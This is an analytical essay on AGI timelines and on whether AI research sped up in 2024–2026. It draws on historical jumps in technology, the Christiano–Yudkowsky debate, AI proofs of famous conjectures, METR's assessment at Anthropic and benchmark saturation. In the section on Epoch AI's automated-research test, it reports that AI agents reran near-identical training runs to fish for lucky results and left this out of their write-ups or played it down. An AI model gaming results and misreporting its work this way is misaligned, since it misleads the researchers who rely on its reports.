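If a discovery unlocks AGI, progress might jump. In its discussion of AGI, AI Impacts counted about five verified jumps in historical trends, but its survey was unfinished. By 2020 the group had examined 38 trends, such as ship size, bridge length and explosive power.

Ten events each clearly produced more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. The atomic bomb brought about 7,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in explosive power per unit of weight. A superconductor discovered in 1987 brought 140 years of progress in the temperature at which superconductors work. The ten also include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. The bomb and the superconductor depended on new science, but the *Great Eastern* resulted mostly from a decision to build on that scale.

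About a third of the trends contained a jump of this size. That overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts picked many of the trends after someone suggested they contained one. Even in this sample, the average trend had only about one such jump per thousand years.

AI Impacts then considers whether AGI is likely to be an exception. One argument for an exception is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes despite small biological differences, so a small improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas AI developers work directly towards useful abilities. A second argument is that developers can copy the first AGI onto many computers at once. However, those computers would already be running slightly worse AI, so copying could enlarge an existing jump but could hardly cause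 one.

The argument closest to Byrnes's is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It would find the argument convincing if intelligence were unusually simple compared with other inventions and simple inventions tended to cause jumps.

Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly when somebody could have invented them years earlier. Byrnes's exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, but neither is very close to AI, because nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for them. Some things also stay undiscovered because they are hard. Byrnes's other comparison, the Riemann hypothesis, was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

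### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

In *Takeoff speeds* and a long 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argues against a jump on the grounds that a weaker version usually comes before a strong one. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. Companies will notice and invest, using up the easy improvements before AGI arrives.

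Progress could be gradual even if AGI needs an idea not yet found. A critic who replied to Byrnes expects the first version of a new kind of AI to be inefficient, run on very large computing clusters and work in combination with LLMs. The critic thinks someone would probably use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill. Byrnes answers that, for progress to be this slow, something would have to hold the new AI back even after it became impressive and researchers had put hundreds of person-years into experiments, and he cannot see what that would be.

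Yudkowsky also pointed to the gap between apes and humans, and replied that continuous causes can have abrupt effects. Physics is continuous, but disasters are not preceded a year earlier by others one-tenth as bad. He expected the world economy to stay close to its usual trend until AGI abruptly ended it, so people would get no warning from economic data.

Christiano complained that such a view implies almost nothing about existing AI, so existing AI cannot test it. Yudkowsky thought a person could understand where a process ends without being able to predict its middle. That is reasonable, but if a view fits both fast and slow progress before AGI, neither can be evidence for it.

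They did find one prediction they disagreed on, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. One critic of Byrnes argues that the huge investment in AI favours gradual progress, also by two to one, because gradual progress predicts such investment and a sudden breakthrough does not. Taken at face value, the two pieces of evidence roughly cancel out.

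Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that no event will signal to everyone that AGI is close, the way a fire alarm tells everyone in a building that it is acceptable to leave. Even the people doing the work often misjudge how near they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that human flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. The essay's examples are selective, since many technologies that seemed distant really were. They are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away, but they do not indicate when it will arrive.

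### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

The claim that present methods cannot produce new ideas became much harder to defend in 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and hundreds more results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

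The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

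*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of Alpöge's announcement, which gives Claude much of the credit for the ideas. Alpöge chose the general approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards the corresponding form of the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge. The proof of a related, already solved problem relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which mimics multiplicity, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

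If that account is right, Claude has had new ideas, which are originary by Benson-Tilsen's definition. The evidence also favours a narrower prediction of Demski's. In 2025 Demski found that LLMs trying to prove new theorems often assumed the conclusion without saying so, but expected that training on harder proofs would eventually force them to invent new abstractions. A proof in Lean cannot assume its conclusion, and Claude's contributions, as Alpöge describes them, partly match the kind of invention Demski expected.

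Marcus, who doubts that LLMs lead to AGI, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) but gave several reasons not to generalise from it. An exceptional mathematician guided Claude for months. They relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, and answers there are much harder to check. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

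Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had not yet introduced any new techniques or concepts. That is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description. Marcus was writing two days after the announcement, and the written proof runs to 250,000 pages, so hardly anyone could have known by then. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding, and that AI proofs do not. This is a serious complaint about the proof's value to mathematics, but the proof may still contain new ideas that its readers have not understood.

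Whether the Deep Blue comparison holds depends on how general the methods are. Deep Blue was built to play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) prefers a comparison with move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which human experts did not expect. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess as well as Go.

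The proof leaves LeCun's position largely unchanged, because he already allowed for great success in mathematics and a proof is little evidence of whether AI can drive or do housework. Benson-Tilsen's position could still hold in a weaker form. Claude may have combined existing mathematics in new ways to settle a question that a person asked in 1859, which is still less than inventing a new field. Demski had described something like this as the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know, and thought that even an AI limited to it would outperform human experts on many questions. The proof also doesn't show that AI can keep learning on the job as people do. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that AI has new ideas and still believe that AGI needs something else.

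The larger effect may be on the hazard rate. Davidson used the slow resolution of famous conjectures as a guide to how often hard research goals succeed, and in 2026 AI settled several within a few months. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea could stay hidden for a long time, and AI helped prove the hypothesis about 17 months later. If AI can also search for learning algorithms, a rate estimated from 70 years of human effort is probably too low. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that can be reliably tested, including ways to make AI better at making AI. Benson-Tilsen had argued that companies are not looking for the right ideas, in which case searching faster would not help.

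The proof also bears on the dispute over continuity. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a proof in about 2035, though that was earlier than July's forecast of the 2040s. Yet AI had already produced weaker results. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem by August. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros lie exactly on one line. Mathematicians had known only that they lie less than 1/2 away from it, until AI proved that the distance is at most 3/8. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes mentioning this result at dinner the night before the announcement, when someone asked whether a full proof was still several years off.

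So a weaker version preceded the strong one, as Christiano would expect, but the interval was too short to help most forecasters. Yudkowsky said that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other mathematical result. People still disagreed about what the result meant when it came.

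## Whether progress has sped up since 2024, and whether AI is the cause

By most measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before. Forecasters who expect steady progress can adopt the newer pace, but those who expect a late acceleration also need to know the cause, because only a speed-up that comes from AI doing AI research should lead to further speed-ups.

### A faster pace since 2024

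METR revised its time-horizon tests early in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that on the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, about half METR's earlier estimate of seven months.

The best score on the ECI began rising faster at around the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and puts the increase in pace at about 90%. It also reports that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months. The size of the change depends on which tasks and dates go into the fit.

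Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of trend to early scores on four measures and checked how well each predicted later scores. Progress had sped up on three of the four: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines fitted these three best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly steepening curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

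The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not trained them for those conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

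Human researchers developed the reasoning methods when AI could do little AI research, so the 2024 acceleration is not by itself evidence that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research has started. The acceleration fits the steady-progress view quite well, as one more case of a new method taking over from an old one.

Progress may have sped up again since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the recent trend in the best ECI score at about 14 points a year. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes that score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so the best score rose about 20 points in that year.

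Two scores are weak evidence of a new trend, though. Epoch AI's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro alone means the gain could be anywhere from 16 to 22 points. Scores also rise unevenly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1, and less than three weeks later Fable 5.2 scored eight points more. At 14 points a year, a gain of that size would take almost seven months.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

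METR studied AI research inside Anthropic because public scores can't show what happens within an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team did not ask to test unreleased models itself.

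METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period began a month before Epoch AI's date for the 2024 acceleration, so this speed-up would be in addition to most of the earlier one. If the growth of time horizons also speeds up twofold, a doubling time of four months would shorten to about two.

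The main public evidence on whether progress has sped up is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which would mean the pace of progress had nearly tripled. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Many of the benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, which makes differences between the newest models harder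 to measure.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. It also suggested that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading. A further possibility is that Anthropic really has sped up more than its rivals. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much less at Google DeepMind than at either. If so, 1.4 might be about right for the industry but too low for Anthropic.

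Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and the analysis of what might hold research back. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves some trust because METR disclosed the redactions and most of the team's disagreements and conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

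Anthropic's statements in the preceding months were close to METR's estimate. In August, according to Brinsa, the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A fuller version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

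### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

Much of the apparent acceleration comes from one model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier AECI trend. At the earlier pace of about 14 points a year, that is five months of progress.

That spring, Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The score might have been a fluke, partly because Anthropic had been behind its rivals and may have been catching up. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and was probably about five times as large. AI might have learned general skills that make long tasks easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress tripled in speed. Todd found the first two most plausible.

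The explanations lead to very different forecasts. Suppose AGI is 42 points away, which would take three years at 14 points a year. A single jump of six points shortens the wait by five months but leaves the later pace unchanged. If the pace has doubled, the wait is 18 months.

The next table shows why it took so long to tell these apart. It starts from a pace of 14 points a year in October 2025 and gives the number of points above the old trend in three cases.

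| Months after October 2025 | Jump of 6 points in month 4 | Slope doubles in October | Jump in month 4, then a slope 1.65 times as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 12.1 |

After six months, the three cases are within 1.5 points of one another, much less than the error in a single model's score. After a year, the jump alone is eight points below the doubled slope, and scores from several models should be enough to show the difference. But a jump combined with a moderately steeper slope is still only two points from the doubled slope.

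Claude Opus 4.7, the first model after Mythos, supported the idea of a jump. It belongs to Anthropic's smaller Opus line and scored only one point above the old trend. If AI had been greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, one might have expected the smaller models to benefit too, although a model released so soon after Mythos would have gained little from research that Mythos helped with.

Unreleased models provide the best evidence that progress did more than jump once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models on METR's chart could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The internal models no longer fit that pattern, because the newest ones kept moving further from the earlier trend. METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which gave the chart later points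 than public releases could. Adding these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published shortly before, to about 1.9.

METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens Todd's second explanation, although a jump could still be consistent with METR's claim. The commenter dprkay (2026) suggested in *dprkay's Shortform* that Mythos might have been on the usual trend for training compute while Opus 4.7 was below it. If so, Mythos would look like a jump mainly because the models around it were small.

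dprkay also had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. Researchers need time to make use of a new model, so dprkay tried starting the change ten weeks later, and the slope became 1.69 times as steep. dprkay's guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times its earlier speed for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that speed. The chart has too few points to test such a detailed story, and dprkay admits that noise could explain the pattern. Still, these fits make a lasting acceleration more likely than a jump alone, and they make an acceleration smaller than 1.9 quite easy to believe.

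### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026. On the main estimate, that means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues use the same figure and say it surprised them. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4% even in their model's most aggressive forecast. Such an unlikely result is reason both to doubt the forecasting model and to check the measurement.

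The timing casts some doubt on the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. The faster pace began in late 2025, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large part then. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic at first attributed the upward bend to human research. In spring 2026, Todd reported an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI was making Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, enough to make progress about 1.2 times as fast. If something other than AI started the acceleration, it may still be contributing.

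Hiring is one possible cause of the acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a non-AI factor. The staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR also heard direct evidence of AI's help from one researcher, who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way before it can do research alone. But METR's reasons for putting AI's share at 80% are redacted, so that number is much less secure than the finding that progress sped up.

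### Cotra's estimate of labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

Training compute grew no faster than before, so software progress had to supply all of the acceleration. If software normally supplies a share *s* of all progress and the overall pace is *k* times as fast as before, then

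software speed-up = 1 + (*k* − 1) / *s*

If the pace of progress has doubled, software has to be advancing three times as fast as before if *s* is one half, or 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because some of the acceleration may have other causes.

The second step allows for the computing power that experiments need, which AI did not increase. Cotra assumed that labour and computing power matter about equally, which makes the pace of software progress proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.

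The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose research effort normally has to double every year to keep software progress steady. At three times the pace, effort has to double every four months. More staff and computers still supply only one of those three yearly doublings, so AI has to supply the other two. The uplift from AI must therefore keep growing to hold the new pace. Because progress had already been fast for several months, Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold.

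Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they would think, read, talk and program ten times as fast. This is different from having ten times as many staff, because ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one.

Each step is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. The table applies only the first two steps, with *s* set to one half. The last column gives labour a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill did in their middle case.

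| Overall pace | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Software speed-up | Uplift if labour counts for half | Uplift if labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 100% | 3.0 | 9 | 27 |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 2.4 | 6 | 15 |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.1 times | 80% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

All four paces are within the range of METR's analyses, yet the uplift runs from 1.3 to 27. An uplift of 27 is hard to believe, so if the doubling is real and AI caused all of it, experiments probably hold research back less than Ho and Whitfill assumed.

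Cotra pointed out that Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. When Todd wrote in the spring, the comparable averages were 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 for Mythos Preview. The rise is probably more informative than the level, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and it treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

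### What Anthropic's coding output implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time-horizon study, worked out what the eightfold increase implies about labour uplift.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and the other half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In a simple production model where AI helps only with the code,

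labour uplift = (growth in code output)^0.5

so eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, extra code is worth less, and researchers respond by spending less time on it. AI must then be speeding up each hour of coding enormously to produce eight times as much code, which leaves researchers much more time for everything else.

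The quality of the code matters more. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose, and in METR's 2025 trial developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. After correcting for this extra length, Anthropic's output rose about 4.4 times and the uplift falls to 2.1. People also produce a lot of barely useful code once writing it takes almost no effort. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone was about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR thought Kwa was relying too much on a single measure.

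An uplift of 2.5 is far below Cotra's tenfold uplift. In Cotra's arithmetic, it makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising. Under Kwa's formula, a tenfold uplift from code alone would require 100 times as much code.

Kwa's data stop in June and Cotra's estimate is for autumn, so both estimates could be right if the uplift grew quickly. It would have had to quadruple, from 2.5 to 10, in about five months. The figure in the staff polls grew nearly that fast, tripling between spring and October. AI may also have begun to help much more with work other than coding. But the simpler explanation is that AI has sped up overall progress by somewhat less than a factor of two. An uplift of 3 to 6 would fit an AI-driven acceleration of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 and require a much smaller change since June.

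That would still be a large change from what careful observers had expected. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely at that time. By Mowshowitz's account, Greenblatt had expected AI to make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during the year.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

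AI did poorly when researchers asked it to do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Owen and Bye compared its results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which took the test, had not seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

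Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's score would be 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from techniques it already had access to.

The agents also misreported their work. When they could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good result. Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Researchers who have to check every result lose some of the time that AI saves them.

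Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the human method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. These models already had the idea available, so carrying out the research must be part of the difficulty.

The findings of METR and of Owen and Bye are compatible, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. One invention is also a small sample. Owen and Bye think recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

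The test is harder to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. By the earlier formula for the maximum speed-up, AI can make researchers ten times as productive only if it takes over at least 90% of their work, or if it speeds up the remaining work too. If people still have to choose the ideas, notice when an experiment has failed and check the results, they are doing well over a tenth of the work. Anthropic's best internal models were probably better than the ones Owen and Bye tested, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

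### What the acceleration says about the feedback loop

Even if AI has caused most of the acceleration, the pace may not keep rising. The feedback loop has several links, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses what the investigation reveals about each.

Davidson's first link is from better AI to more research labour. METR's estimate implies that labour uplift at Anthropic rose a lot while AECI scores rose only as much as they would have in two years at the old rate. Davidson had expected much less extra labour from that much progress, and now thinks the link is much stronger.

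The second is from research labour to total research effort, which depends on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments holds researchers back. Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also speeds up. Davidson finds it more plausible that the shortage caps progress at several times today's pace, but a doubling is too small to test this moderate view. Some algorithms may also work only at larger training scales, in which case progress could slow once companies stopped building bigger models. METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident and Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson therefore made only a small change to this part of the estimate.

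The last link is from research effort to better AI. Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier to make, rather than from more research effort. Davidson raised the estimate of this link a little because a given amount of effort had produced more progress than expected. Someone who credits AI with less of the speed-up should raise their estimate more, unless staff numbers or computing power for experiments also grew faster than before. This exception could be important, because hiring was apparently one of the causes of the speed-up.

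Davidson concluded that the evidence makes accelerating progress more likely but that it "could still go either way". A rough calculation supports that caution. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, AECI scores have recently risen about 29 points a year. Even if AI gave researchers no uplift in October 2025 and a tenfold uplift a year later, each AECI point would have made them only about 8% more productive. The staff polls, which rose from 4 to 12 in about six months, give almost the same figure. If AECI and ECI points are worth about the same, 8% is close to Cunningham and colleagues' earlier estimate of 9% but well below the 15% they think AI needs to keep speeding itself up without more staff or chips. An 8% gain per point would be enough only if the returns to research effort, *r*, were about 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

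## Whether the measured trends show how far away AGI is

Time horizons and the ECI have risen faster since 2024, but these trends can indicate when AGI will arrive only if the measures track progress towards it. If a measure's tasks are tidier than real work, AI can do very well on them and still be far from AGI. If it has too few tasks that the best models fail, researchers can't tell how good those models are.

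### When the tests run out

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score close to the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, in 2025. When the new exam came out, the best model scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. A new exam lets researchers keep measuring progress, but there is no obvious way to compare its scores with those on the old one.

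The time horizon and the ECI put different tests on one scale, but they still need tasks that the best models fail. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 but acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few such tasks (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 soon made the shortage worse. Cotra reported that it solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. This is why its 12-hour horizon came with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. For a steady-progress forecaster, that means 15 months of uncertainty about the date of AGI if the horizon doubles every four months, or 25 months if it doubles every seven.

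As a test nears saturation, its results also depend more on how researchers analyse them. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those for earlier ones.

METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast AI is improving than of its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times that METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and AI has been improving faster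 than the chart shows.

The much longer tasks in METR's November update are harder to use. Newsroom America notes that the times humans would take to do them are estimates, and a computer cannot simply check the answers to the open-ended ones. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI abilities as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

AI may also be able to finish very long projects without a very long time horizon. Cotra points out that people can split most month-long software projects into smaller pieces, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AIs might manage others and finish projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. But if it did work, 80 hours would be a better target than 2,000, and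 AI would reach it 19 months sooner if horizons doubled every four months.

### Tidier tasks than real work

AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its date depends on the kinds of work where AI is weakest. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons for both software and screen-based computer use double every four months, AI would reach any given horizon in screen-based computer use about two years later than in software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

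AI also does worse on software tasks when the standard is closer to an employer's. According to METR, performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

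The choice of tasks could also make the measured pace misleading. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that AI cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. Tasks that look hopeless for AI are less likely to be included, so scores may rise faster than AI's ability across all work.

### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI and Google had published how often AI agents succeed at tasks set by the companies' own staff. Naam used these figures to derive an internal time horizon, the length of task at which the agents succeed 80% of the time. For comparison, he used the models' ECI scores to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's tasks.

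The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by factors of 111 and 114. Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading edge of AI on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer test of the benchmarks, because both horizons in each ratio are for the same models.

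Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's own publications allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report that Naam used, estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, as the task lengths.

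| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his estimate of the level looks reasonable, but his claim about growth is less secure. At 80% success the internal horizon hardly grew, as he says, but at 50% it doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. The 80% figures are also extrapolated a long way, from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success falls equally steeply with task length in both months, the horizon doubles every three and a half months at either success rate, and there is no sign of a growing gap. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed,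 so some of the growth may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

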